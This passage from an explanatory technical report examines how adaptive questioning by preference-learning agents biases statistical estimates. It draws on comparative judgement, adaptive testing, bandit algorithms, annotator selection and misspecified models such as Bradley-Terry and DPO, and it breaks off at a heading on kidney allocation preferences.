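Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 with 15 rounds should remove the inflation, but he also asked whether adaptivity was worth the trouble when random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower. Another large platform, No More Marking, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of the reliability concerns.

Computerised adaptive tests do not have this problem, even though they match each student with exercises of suitable difficulty. Verhavert and colleagues explain that test developers measure the difficulty of each exercise beforehand, usually on several hundred students, and then hold it fixed. In adaptive comparative judgement, both essays in a pair have uncertain scores, and an error in one score affects the other. Verhavert and colleagues propose comparing new essays only with a reference set whose scores are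 already fixed. An agent that starts with no knowledge of any option has the same problem as the essay software, but it could use a similar reference set if it had reliable scores for some options.

### Same likelihood, different bias

Hamilton and Tawn confirm that the selection factor drops out for essays as it did for the assistant, so the same comparisons and answers give the same scores whether the schedule was adaptive or random. But the two schedules tend to produce different data. When two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and the model then gives it a very high score for beating a strong opponent. Adaptive pairing produces many more of these comparisons, and with only a few comparisons per essay, later results often don't correct the exaggerated score.

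They compare this with two ways of estimating a success rate. The observed share of successes is an unbiased estimate if the analyst fixes the number of trials, but a biased one if the analyst continues until a fixed number of successes. For example, if the assistant kept asking until the first "yes", the observed share of "yes" answers would average 0.69 for the user whose true rate is 0.5.

Ordinary standard errors treat the set of compared pairs as fixed. This is reasonable if the set is ancillary, meaning that its probability does not depend on the unknown scores. The set is ancillary under a random schedule because every possible set of pairs is equally likely, whatever the scores are. But an adaptive schedule is more likely to pair essays of similar quality, so the set of pairs carries information about the scores.

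The selection factor contains no scores only because it takes the earlier answers as known. Without them, the choice of queries is evidence about what those answers were. Under the ask-again rule, for example, the assistant asks a second time only if the first answer was "no". If an analyst imagined repeating the study with the number of questions fixed at two, they would include only sessions that began with "no". In those sessions, the observed share averages 0.25 for a user whose rate is 0.5.

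### Four penalties and a bootstrap

An essay that wins all its comparisons has no finite maximum likelihood score, so analysts usually add a penalty that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Hamilton and Tawn tested four:

- The ε-adjustment changes the number of wins slightly, so that an item with 20 wins out of 20 counts as having 19.7. No More Marking uses a version of it.
- The dummy-item method gives every item a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an imaginary item of average quality.
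- The α-adjustment gives every item an extra 0.3 wins and 0.3 losses, spread evenly over all the other items.
- Firth's method, published in 1993, removes the largest term in a formula for the bias. In this setting the available software calculates that term as if the set of comparisons were ancillary.

They simulated assessments of 100 items over 20 rounds, with each item appearing once per round. The true scores had a standard deviation of 2 and followed a normal, two-peaked or skewed distribution. They paired items either at random or by the Swiss system. For each of the six combinations of distribution and pairing method, they ran 1,000 assessments and analysed them with all four penalties.

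Every penalty kept the bias small with random pairs, but with Swiss pairs all four gave weak items scores that were too low and strong items scores that were too high. The α-adjustment reduced this bias much more than the others did, and it was the only one whose scores had about the right spread. The ε-adjustment fails here because it depends on an item's proportion of wins. A strong item that meets random opponents might win 19 times out of 20, and the penalty then takes away 0.27 of a win. If it meets only strong opponents, it might win 12 times, and the penalty shrinks to 0.06. The α-adjustment depends instead on the item's expected results against the whole field, which don't change with the schedule.

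Hamilton and Tawn then reanalysed the 150 English essays. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated scores. The combined data, with about 31 judgements per essay, give the best indication of the true spread.

| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | Combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | not available | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment (0.3) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
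| Dummy item (0.25) | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment (0.3) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment (0.5) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The choice of penalty makes little difference with random pairs, but with adaptive pairs it moves the spread anywhere from 1.43 to 4.02. An α of 0.5 brings the adaptive result into line with the combined data but compresses the random result too much, so no single setting suits both schedules. Several of these penalties are equivalent to Bayesian priors, so the table also shows that adaptive pairing can make the result depend much more heavily on the prior, even though the selection is ignorable.

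Hamilton and Tawn's main proposal is to measure the bias by simulation and subtract it, a form of the statistical technique known as the bootstrap:

1. Estimate the scores from the real assessment.
2. Treat these estimates as the truth and simulate new assessments with the same pairing rule. For a Swiss schedule, keep the real first round, which is the only ancillary part.
3. Estimate the scores again from each simulated assessment.
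4. Subtract the average difference between the simulated and original estimates from the original estimate.

If an essay's original score is 3.0 and its simulated scores average 3.6, the procedure overshoots by about 0.6, so the corrected score is 2.4. Hamilton and Tawn tested this correction on 100 assessments for each of the six combinations, with 40 simulations per assessment. It brought the bias close to zero in every case. It also greatly reduced the average error under the Swiss schedule, but offered little improvement over a penalty alone for random pairs. The spread of the simulated scores also provides a confidence interval.

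The method requires knowing the exact pairing rule. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply it to the 150 essays because the adaptive software's specification was not available. The designer of a preference-learning agent has the code and can rerun it on simulated users. But the simulations assume that people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals can fail

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the estimate's error follows a bell curve in large samples. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, explain that for data collected in sequence, versions of the theorem require the total variance to become predictable. If chance results early on determine how much data each option receives, the total variance may never become predictable.

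Bibaut and Kallus give examples with a two-stage design, which could work as follows. An assistant tries two reply styles 250 times each and records whether the user is satisfied. For the next 500 replies, it uses the style that did better 90% of the time and the other style 10% of the time. The user's true satisfaction rate is 50% with either style. If the first style has a lucky start, it ends up with about 700 answers, 36% of them from the trial stage. If it has an unlucky start, it ends up with about 300, 83% of them from the trial stage, so later answers dilute bad luck less than good luck. On average, the style's observed satisfaction rate is 0.6 percentage points too high after a lucky start and 1.5 points too low after an unlucky one. The error is a mixture of these two cases and does not follow a bell curve. A larger experiment with the same proportions has the same problem. Bibaut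 and Kallus show that the problem disappears in this design if the trial stage's share of the total shrinks toward zero, because the early luck then hardly affects the final average.

The failure is most likely when options are equally good or nearly so. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, simulated 1,000 rounds of Thompson sampling, in which an algorithm picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. With two equally good options, the standardised error of the ordinary average was clearly not normally distributed, and weights based on the selection probabilities brought it much closer to normal. They also warn that a confidence interval can be valid in the limit for every fixed true value and still be unreliable in practice, because at every sample size there may be some true values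 for which its coverage falls short by the same margin.

Wang and colleagues calculate the size of the error for UCB1, a widely used algorithm that always picks the option with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that shrinks as the option accumulates trials. Options with low early rewards get fewer later trials to correct their averages, so those averages tend to be too low. With three equally good options, 1,000 rounds and normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of about 1, a test of whether one option's average is below its true value should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but by their formula it does so 6.8% of the time. With 10,000 rounds the figure is still 6.6%. A test in the other direction gives too few false alarms, and the two errors nearly cancel in an ordinary two-sided interval. They would not cancel for an analyst who tests only whether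 users like a feature less than some threshold.

If one option is clearly the best, the bias is much smaller than the standard error for every option. More exploration also reduces the bias, but within this family of algorithms, halving it relative to the standard error means giving up about four times as much reward.

Bayesian and repeated-sampling answers can come to agree as data accumulate. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) prove that when pairs are chosen adaptively, the posterior settles on the true scores and approaches a bell curve around them. To meet the proof's conditions, they have the software sometimes pick a pair at random.

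## What if the agent chooses questions or people using information it does not record?

An analyst can leave the selection rule out of the analysis only if the data include everything the rule used. This is easy when the same program asks the questions and draws the conclusions. But an assistant may use months of chat history to pick a question, then log only the question and answer for a reward model to learn from. The selection can then be ignorable for the assistant, which has the full history, but not for the reward model, which has only the log.

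Designers have good reasons to let an assistant use what it remembers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, built an agent that serves the same user over many online tasks, such as booking travel and shopping. It uses past interactions, a stored profile and the current task to decide what to ask. A user who has booked two hotels for conferences will probably need flights too, so the agent may ask about seats. Some preferences are worth asking about over a series of 20 tasks, but not for any single task. In tests with artificial user profiles, the agent learned 80% of these, compared with 5% for a rule based only on the current task.

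An assistant can also choose its questions based on a guess about the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps a weighted list of what a request might mean and asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. On a household-planning benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. A log of its questions would contain few answers about requests it found clear.

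### The sampler and the analyst

Survey statisticians met this problem because the person who analyses a survey often did not draw the sample. Sugden and Smith (1984), in *Ignorable and informative designs in survey sampling inference*, call these two people the analyst and the sampler. The sampler uses certain facts about everyone in the population to decide whom to include. Sugden and Smith show that a design the sampler can ignore may become informative for an analyst who has only some of those facts.

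The earlier derivation shows where the difference comes from. Let m be what the assistant remembers about the user. The assistant picks query t with probability p(qₜ | hₜ₋₁, m, φ), which contains no preference parameter once m is in the record. An analyst without m has to average over everything the memory might have held:

S(θ, φ) = Σₘ p(m | θ) ∏ₜ p(qₜ | hₜ₋₁, m, φ).

If users with different preferences have different chat histories, p(m | θ) depends on θ. The selection factor then also depends on θ and no longer cancels. The factor still cancels if the memory is unrelated to preferences, or if the assistant doesn't use the memory to choose.

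The analyst may not need the whole memory. Sugden and Smith's main condition requires the selection probability to be the same for every set of facts consistent with the information the analyst has. If the selection rule uses only one number from the chat history, such as a predicted probability that the user likes short replies, the log can hold that number instead of the chats, which is also better for privacy. The analyst then has to include the number in the model as evidence about the user.

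The same selection can be ignorable for one purpose and not for another. In an example that Sugden and Smith take from earlier work, every unit in a population has a size and a response that is, on average, proportional to that size. The sampler observes one unit and tells the analyst its size and response. The sampler may have picked a unit at random, picked one with probability proportional to size, or picked the largest. The posterior for the ratio of response to size is the same in all three cases, but the prediction for the population total differs because it depends on the sizes of the unobserved units, which must all be smaller if the sampler picked the largest. Similarly, an agent that questions only an app's heaviest users might correctly learn how much a feature is worth per hour of use, but an analyst who assumed those users were typical would overestimate the feature's total value.

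### Asking one group more than another

The effect is easiest to see when the agent chooses whom to ask. Suppose the target population has two groups of equal size. People in the first group prefer a certain option 80% of the time and people in the second 20%, so the overall rate is 50%. The agent sends 900 of its 1,000 queries to the first group and 100 to the second. It receives 720 answers in favour of the option from the first group and 20 from the second. An analyst who sees only the answers estimates the overall rate as 740/1,000, or 74%.

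If the log shows which group each respondent belongs to, the analyst can estimate the two rates separately, as 720/900 = 0.8 and 20/100 = 0.2. Weighting them by the groups' shares of the population gives

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

Recording the group removes the bias, but the estimate is still less precise because few answers came from the second group. Its standard error is 0.021, compared with 0.013 if the agent had asked each group 500 times. About 360 queries split evenly between the groups would have given the same precision as these 1,000.

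The calculation also requires each group's share of the target population, but the log records only that 90% of the answers came from the first group. *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs* (Eggen and Verhelst, 2011) makes the same point about school tests. Testers can estimate each group's share from a random sample of all students, but if they decide how many students to take from each group, they must know the shares in advance.

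### Internal and external selection

An analyst who has recorded the variable behind a choice should not always group people by it. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn (2024), in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, distinguish two kinds of selection in educational testing. Internal selection uses the student's answers on the test itself, as an adaptive test does. External selection uses other information related to ability, such as level of education, as a targeted test does when it gives easier exercises to students in lower grades.

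Let θ be the student's ability, y the answers, and g the route, meaning the set of exercises that the rule assigned. Preferences can take the place of ability, and queries the place of exercises. Each kind of selection has one conditional independence that holds and one that fails:

- Internal: p(g | θ, y) = p(g | y), but p(g | θ, y) ≠ p(g | θ).
- External: p(g | θ, y) = p(g | θ), but p(g | θ, y) ≠ p(g | y).

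Under internal selection, as with the stay-or-switch rule, the route adds no information about ability once the analyst has the answers. A lucky guess can send a student to the harder exercises, so ability alone doesn't determine the route. Under external selection, two students of equal ability have the same chance of each route, however well they answered. But a limited number of answers reveals ability only roughly, so the route gives the analyst more information about it.

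The analyst can rely on the definition of internal selection only if y means the answers in the data. Jewsbury and colleagues therefore require the analysis to include all the answers that determined the route. An adaptive agent whose log omits its first few questions does not meet this requirement.

### Sixty thousand simulated students

Jewsbury and colleagues simulated both kinds of selection with the same pool of exercises. In the basic version of the response model they used, the probability of a correct answer is

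P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the exercise's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the probability rises with ability. Some exercises used extended versions that allow for guessing or partial credit.

Each design had 60,000 simulated test takers, and each simulation was run 100 times. In the adaptive design, everyone first took a routing module of 16 to 18 exercises. Based on their scores on its multiple-choice exercises, about 7,000 then took an easy module, 29,000 a medium one and 24,000 a hard one. The targeted design had three groups of 20,000 test takers, with average abilities of −1, 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group. Everyone again took a routing module, but their group alone determined whether their second module was easy, medium or hard. The two designs therefore leave similar gaps in the data.

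They analysed each dataset with two models. The one-group model assumes a single distribution of ability for everyone. The multigroup model has a separate distribution for the people on each route, but assumes that an exercise has the same difficulty and discrimination for everyone who takes it. The table shows the average bias for each type of module, followed in brackets by the root mean square error, a measure of typical error size.

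| Estimate | Adaptive, one group | Targeted, multigroup | Targeted, one group | Adaptive, multigroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, routing | 0.00 (0.03) | 0.01 (0.04) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.04 (0.09) |
| Discrimination, easy | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.02 (0.05) | −0.15 (0.16) | 0.72 (0.74) |
| Discrimination, medium | 0.02 (0.07) | 0.03 (0.07) | −0.16 (0.17) | 0.81 (0.82) |
| Discrimination, hard | −0.01 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.06) | −0.20 (0.21) | 0.67 (0.67) |
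| Difficulty, routing | 0.03 (0.06) | 0.04 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Difficulty, easy | 0.03 (0.13) | 0.05 (0.12) | 0.10 (0.28) | −0.33 (0.45) |
| Difficulty, medium | 0.04 (0.09) | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.00 (0.21) | −0.10 (0.32) |
| Difficulty, hard | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.17) | 0.05 (0.18) |

The one-group model works for the adaptive test and the multigroup model for the targeted test, with no average bias above 0.05 in either case. Using the wrong model mostly biases the difficulty estimates for the second modules, which only some test takers saw. Ignoring the groups in the targeted test makes easy exercises look too hard and hard ones too easy. Grouping by route in the adaptive test has the opposite effect, though the error for hard exercises is slight.

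The averages can hide errors. Under the one-group model, the estimated difficulty of medium exercises in the targeted test has an average bias of 0.00, but the typical error is 0.21, about twice that of the correct model. The one-group model overestimated the difficulty of some exercises and underestimated that of others, and these errors cancelled in the average.

Adding groups to the adaptive test biased the discrimination of the second-module exercises by 0.67 to 0.81, about four times as much as leaving groups out of the targeted test did.

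### Why grouping repairs one and damages the other

In a targeted test, the multigroup model works because group membership affects the answers only through ability. Eggen and Verhelst show this with two simulated samples of 1,000 students whose average abilities are −1 and 1. The weaker students took exercises 1 to 6 and the stronger ones took 4 to 9. A model with a single distribution of ability underestimated the gap between the samples, so it attributed some of the weaker students' mistakes to the exercises. It estimated the difficulty of the easiest exercise at −1.52 instead of the true −2.0, and that of the hardest at 1.48 instead of 2.0. With a separate distribution for each sample, the estimates were −1.98 and 2.00.

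*The Role of Collateral Information about Examinees in Item Parameter Estimation* (Mislevy and Sheehan, 1989) distinguishes between cases where background information only makes the estimates more precise and cases where correct inference requires it. Eggen and Verhelst later concluded that correct inference from targeted tests always requires it.

In an adaptive test, some people on the hard route got there partly because they were lucky in the first module. The multigroup model doesn't allow for luck in who took which route, so it attributes all of their good results to higher ability. Jewsbury and colleagues describe this as using the routing answers twice. The inflated discrimination probably has a related cause. People on the same route have similar scores in the first module, so the model estimates that they hardly differ in ability. It can then fit the differences in their later results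 only if the exercises are extremely sensitive to ability.

The two groups of respondents illustrate the double use. Suppose the agent asks 500 people from each group one question, then asks a second question only of those who favoured the option. It logs every answer but not each person's group. In the first round, 400 people from the first group and 100 from the second favour the option. In the second round, 400 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 340 of these 500 people favour it again.

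| | People who favoured the option first | People who did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average rate | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Estimate when the analyst groups by route | 840/1,000 = 0.84 | 0/500 = 0 | 0.42 |
| Estimate from second answers only | 340/500 = 0.68 | none | 0.68 |

Grouping by route exaggerates the gap between the two sets of people from 0.36 to 0.84, because the first answer both defines the set and counts towards its rate. The correct analysis treats all 1,000 people as one population in which individual rates can vary. Everyone answered the first question and 500 answers were favourable, so the estimated average rate is 500/1,000 = 0.50. The second answers show how much people differ. If the log holds only the second answers, the analyst cannot tell that 0.68 is too high.

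Many real designs mix the two kinds of selection. Jewsbury and colleagues cite PIAAC, an international survey of adults' skills. People who say they are not familiar with computers take a test that doesn't adapt. Everyone else takes an adaptive test whose routes depend on their earlier answers, education and native-speaker status. The analyst should include computer familiarity, education and native-speaker status in the model, but should not group people by their adaptive routes. An assistant's running estimate of a user is a similar mixture, since it may start from chat memory and then change with every answer. A designer should log the starting estimate separately so that an analyst can group users by it. Grouping them by the final estimate would use their answers twice.

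### Preferences, groups and unseen answers

The harm from using unrecorded information depends on what that information reveals and on whether the analyst wants to learn about one person or a population. In *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, Mislevy and Wu (1996) studied the problem for a single student's ability, separately considering adaptive tests, targeted tests, omitted answers and students' choice of tasks.

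**Selection on preferences alone.** Suppose the assistant uses chat memory to find people who like the option, so that 90% of those it asks have a rate of 0.8 and 10% have a rate of 0.2. Each person's answers are still a fair sample of what that person wants. With only a few answers, an analyst who assumes the two groups are equal in size can misjudge the individual, as in the earlier example of the app whose users limit how often it may ask, but further answers soon outweigh that assumption. If only two out of ten answers favour the option, the probability that the person's rate is 0.8 is below 1%, whether the analyst starts from 0.5 or from the correct 0.9. More answers per person don't correct the population estimate, because the wrong mix of people is still answering. Recording age or occupation may not help either, if the assistant favours people who like the option within every age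 group and occupation. The log needs to include the assistant's initial estimate for everyone in the population, including those it didn't ask.

**Selection on group membership.** Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask a chatbot about niche topics and also prefer detailed answers full of jargon. Expertise is a confounder here because it affects both the queries and the preferences. An estimate for all users will be biased unless the analyst knows who the experts are, though an estimate for one expert who has answered many questions of the relevant kind need not be. If the analyst does know, they can avoid the bias as long as potential answers are independent of which queries people received, among people with the same expertise, and every kind of query has some chance of reaching each group.

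The second of these requirements can fail even if the log is complete. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on comparisons that some labellers judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used synthetic labels for how each kind of labeller would have judged the other's prompts. The models received each labeller's objective as an input, but when each objective occurred only with its own type of prompt, accuracy on the opposite combinations fell to just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of these combinations. A model design that discouraged the learned features from encoding the objective also helped, especially when objective and prompt type were strongly linked. Logging therefore cannot make up for the missing data when an agent never asks one group a certain kind of question.

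**Selection on the unseen answer.** Suppose one user wants a short reply half the time. They want one 80% of the time after sending a terse message and 20% after a longer one. The two kinds of message are equally common, but the assistant sends 90% of its queries after terse ones. As with the two groups, a log that omits the messages gives a rate of 0.74 instead of 0.50. Asking the same user more often will not help. Even if the analyst knows the user's preferences exactly, the timing of the query is evidence about the answer on that occasion, so the selection is neither internal nor external.

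An average over many such users is also wrong, even if the assistant asks the right mix of people. Here the designer can fix the problem by recording the message's style, which the assistant saw. Fixing it is much harder when respondents themselves decide whether to answer.

### Choosing annotators for their expertise

Several methods choose respondents deliberately. The method in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) draws queries uniformly at random and picks the teacher (the respondent) whose answer should be most informative. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) compared choosing teachers with assigning them at random on a conference recommendation task. The agent that could choose its teachers earned a consistently higher expected reward, while the agent with random teachers usually failed to find the best option.

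A teacher's expertise may also depend on the question. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) models teachers whose reliability varies from query to query, and the agent has to learn this reliability because it cannot see it. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects conversations and teachers together to make the reward estimate as precise as possible. This method outperformed random selection and methods that choose only the conversation or only the teacher.

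An agent that seeks out reliable people can bias the result even if everyone wants the same thing. The two annotators from the earlier example pick response A 88% and 62% of the time when it leads response B by one point. If each gives half the answers, A wins 75% of them. If the agent sends 90% of its queries to the more reliable annotator, A wins 85%. An analyst who doesn't know who answered and fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model would estimate A's lead at 1.1 points in the first case and 1.8 in the second. An analyst who knew who gave each answer and how reliable each annotator was would estimate one point in both.

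If people want different things, choosing experts also changes whose preferences count. *The Expertise Problem* defines expertise as judging reliably according to one's own preferences, so someone with unusual tastes can be an expert. An agent that measured expertise by agreement with the majority would mistake unusual tastes for poor judgement. In the two-group example, most answers favour the option, so a respondent from the first group agrees with the majority 80% of the time and one from the second group only 20%. The agent would therefore ask the second group even less often.

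For an analyst to allow for these choices, the log needs more than the query and the answer:

- A pseudonym for each respondent, with every characteristic that the selection rule used. If the rule used a guess about the person's aims, the log should hold the guess. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking people to explain their choices, which could reveal aims that no profile contains.
- The agent's estimate of each respondent's reliability at the time of the query, and what it based the estimate on. If it used earlier answers, those answers must be in the log too.
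- The respondents the agent could have asked for each query, and the probability with which it picked each of them. These probabilities also make it possible to correct the estimate by weighting.
- The conditions in which people worked. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these can shift paid annotators' judgements and that the shift can carry over into the reward model. It presents this as a plausible, testable risk and does not claim to have found it in any deployed model. If an agent sends its hardest queries to whoever is available at the end of a shift, an analyst without the times could mistake tiredness for a preference.

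## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

A complete log does not help if the response model leaves out something important. Suppose the assistant records the context of every answer, but its model uses a single probability r that the user picks the short reply on any occasion. The user's actual rates are 0.9 at work and 0.3 during leisure. No value of r matches how the user answers in both contexts, so the model is misspecified.

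If the assistant sends 80% of its queries to work, the share of short replies, and with it the estimate of r, will settle at

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

The true share for the target population is 0.60, which the same model would have estimated if half the queries had been asked at work. The selection is ignorable in both cases, but the remaining likelihood comes from a wrong model, and the two rules supply it with different data. Collecting more answers only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The 95% interval is 0.75–0.81 after 1,000 queries and 0.777–0.783 after 100,000.

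An agent that maximises expected information gain would have no reason to correct the imbalance, since under this model queries at work and in leisure are equally informative about r. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that active learning uses its model both to choose the data and to interpret them, so a wrong model can do damage at both steps.

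### The limit depends on the queries

Let p(y | q) be the true probability of answer y to query q, and f(y | q, θ) the probability under the model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

D(q, θ) = Σ_y p(y | q) log [p(y | q) / f(y | q, θ)].

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. If a share d(q) of all queries are q, then with unlimited answers the estimate converges on

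θ*(d) = the θ that minimises Σ_q d(q) D(q, θ).

This is because, as answers accumulate, the log-likelihood divided by the number of answers approaches Σ_q d(q) Σ_y p(y | q) log f(y | q, θ), which equals a constant minus the weighted divergence. The θ that maximizes the likelihood therefore minimizes the divergence. A Bayesian posterior normally concentrates on the same θ, because the prior matters less with more answers.

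If the model is right, the true θ makes every divergence zero, so it minimizes the weighted sum under any weights. The mix of queries then affects only how quickly the agent learns, as long as no other θ fits the queries equally well. If the model is wrong, a better fit to some queries means a worse fit to others, and the weights determine the compromise. In the one-rate model, the best-fitting rate is the average of the user's rates, weighted by how often the assistant asked in each context. The best compromise for the target population, 0.60, is off by 0.30 in both contexts. The estimate of 0.78 is off by 0.12 at work and by 0.48 in leisure.

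### The same opinions can produce different winners

The Bradley-Terry model can fail in this way when people disagree. Suppose 60% of respondents rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A's equal win rates against B and C would require B and C to have the same score.

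*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies what happens when a model ignores such differences between respondents. With unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also proves this result. An option's Borda count is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other options. The count is 1.4 for B, 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C, so the model ranks B first.

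An agent that looks for closely matched options will tend not to compare B with C, because B always wins. If fewer than one in seven comparisons is between B and C, and the other two pairs are equally common, the same model ranks A first. Either A or B is a defensible winner, since a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. But choosing between them depends on how people's preferences should be combined, and the agent's choice of comparisons should not decide that.

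In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) found that the mix of pairs also matters in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. They prove that DPO minimises the weighted divergence above, with each pair weighted by the number of times it was compared. Even if everyone answers according to a single Bradley-Terry model, a network with a limited number of parameters may not be able to represent the true scores.

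In one example, responses X, Y and Z have true scores of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has one adjustable parameter, α, and can only give them scores of α, −α and 0 respectively. Comparisons of X with Z are best fit by α = 1, which wrongly ranks X above Y. Comparisons of X with Y are best fit by α = −0.5, which correctly ranks Y first. The model wrongly ranks X first if more than about 65% of the comparisons are between X and Z and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. The trained model can then produce worse responses on average than it did before training, even with unlimited data.

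*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds. DPO moves probability towards responses that are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, so the result depends on which responses the dataset contains.

### Curves and straight lines

In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) measured how much harm an unrepresentative mix of queries can do. They compared each trained model with the best-fitting model, the version with the lowest expected error on the target population. They defined active learning bias as the extra error of a model trained on actively chosen queries, as a proportion of the best-fitting model's error.

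They started with regression, in which each answer is a number. The true relationship was a quadratic curve plus random noise with a standard deviation of 100, and the target population was spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 100. They fitted a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic, using either the 100 most informative queries ("active" queries) or 100 random ones, and ran 1,000 simulated experiments. With the quadratic and cubic models, which can both represent the true curve, active queries reduced the error faster than random queries and reached the same final level. With the straight line, active queries gave a larger error than random ones.

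A simpler case shows why. The most informative places to measure a straight line are its two ends. If the true curve is y = x² between 0 and 1, measurements at the ends give the line y = x, while evenly spread measurements give y = x − 1/6. The first line is too high everywhere between the ends, and its average squared error is six times that of the second.

The bias comes from the mix of queries, not from adapting to the answers. In this type of regression, the most informative next query does not depend on earlier answers, so the experimenter could write down the whole schedule in advance.

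The bias also grew with the degree of misspecification, which Sloman and colleagues define as the average divergence between the truth and the best-fitting model. The agent followed the same query schedule however badly the line fitted, so the same unrepresentative mix of queries produced more bias when the fit was worse. The researchers found this pattern again when they fitted a quadratic to a cubic curve.

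### Two hundred gambles

Sloman and colleagues then simulated people choosing whether to accept a gamble. Accepting a gamble won an amount G with probability p and otherwise lost an amount L, while declining it changed nothing. They generated 200 gambles at random and made them equally common in the target population.

The model they fitted was a simple form of expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk. It gives a gamble the value

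V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α,

and the person accepts it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−εV)). The parameter α determines how value grows with the amount of money, and ε how closely choices follow value. The model had to learn only α.

The simulated people followed prospect theory, which describes actual choices better. It replaces probabilities with weights, and it multiplies losses by a factor λ, here between 1 and 2, because people tend to mind losing money more than they enjoy winning it:

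V = w(p)G^α − λw(1 − p)L^α, where w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

Under expected utility, an even chance of winning or losing $10 has V = 0 for every α, so the model predicts that the person will accept half the time, no matter how much data on α is collected. But a person who follows prospect theory with α = γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5 accepts only 33% of the time.

Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 queries each. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, active and random queries both brought the error close to its lowest possible value, but active queries did so sooner. When the people followed prospect theory, active queries gave systematically larger errors than random ones. The bias was generally larger when the model was further from the truth, although this relationship was weaker than in the regression tests.

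### Assuming noisier answers

The bias was smaller when the model assumed that answers were noisier than they really were. In the regression tests, raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 made the final error almost the same for active querying as for random querying. This also changes which queries are most informative, so Sloman and colleagues repeated the test with the original queries. The bias fell by nearly the same amount, so the benefit came almost entirely from the model's less confident predictions.

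For the gambles, lowering the model's ε from 1 to 0.1 while the simulated people kept an ε of 1 again reduced the bias. In another test with yes-or-no answers, the bias shrank as the assumed noise increased, but it never disappeared.

The disadvantage is that the agent then learns less from each answer. In the earlier example, where A either leads or trails B by one point, the probability that A leads was 0.73 after a single choice of A. With ε at 0.1 instead of 1, reaching that probability would take ten choices of A in a row. An agent that assumes too much noise can therefore need so many queries that it loses the benefit of choosing them actively.

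### Two answers from the same program

The formula for the limit takes the mix of queries as given. But an adaptive agent uses its fitted model to choose queries, so the mix and the estimate affect each other, and there may be more than one combination of the two at which they can settle.

Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, demonstrate this with LinUCB, a relative of UCB1 that predicts each option's reward from the context. The two contexts, coded as −4 and 1, are equally common. A good option has an average reward of 1/2 in both contexts, and a poor one has an average reward of 1/12. LinUCB uses an incorrect model in which an option's reward is a constant multiplied by the context's code. Across 2,500 runs of 10,000 steps each, the estimated constants fell into two clusters. When the program picked options at random instead, the estimates formed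 only one cluster.

Each cluster can sustain itself. If the algorithm mostly uses the good option in context 1, it estimates a positive constant for that option. It then predicts a negative reward for the good option in context −4, so it uses the poor option there. If it mostly uses the good option in context −4, it estimates a negative constant, predicts a negative reward for the good option in context 1, and uses the poor option there. Chance events early on could therefore lead two copies of an agent to different conclusions about the same user.

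Guo and Xu show that a selection rule will settle if the statistics it uses converge and its selection probabilities change smoothly with them. Rules that switch abruptly between options are riskier, especially if their exploration depends on a complex model.

### Preferences about who should get a kidney

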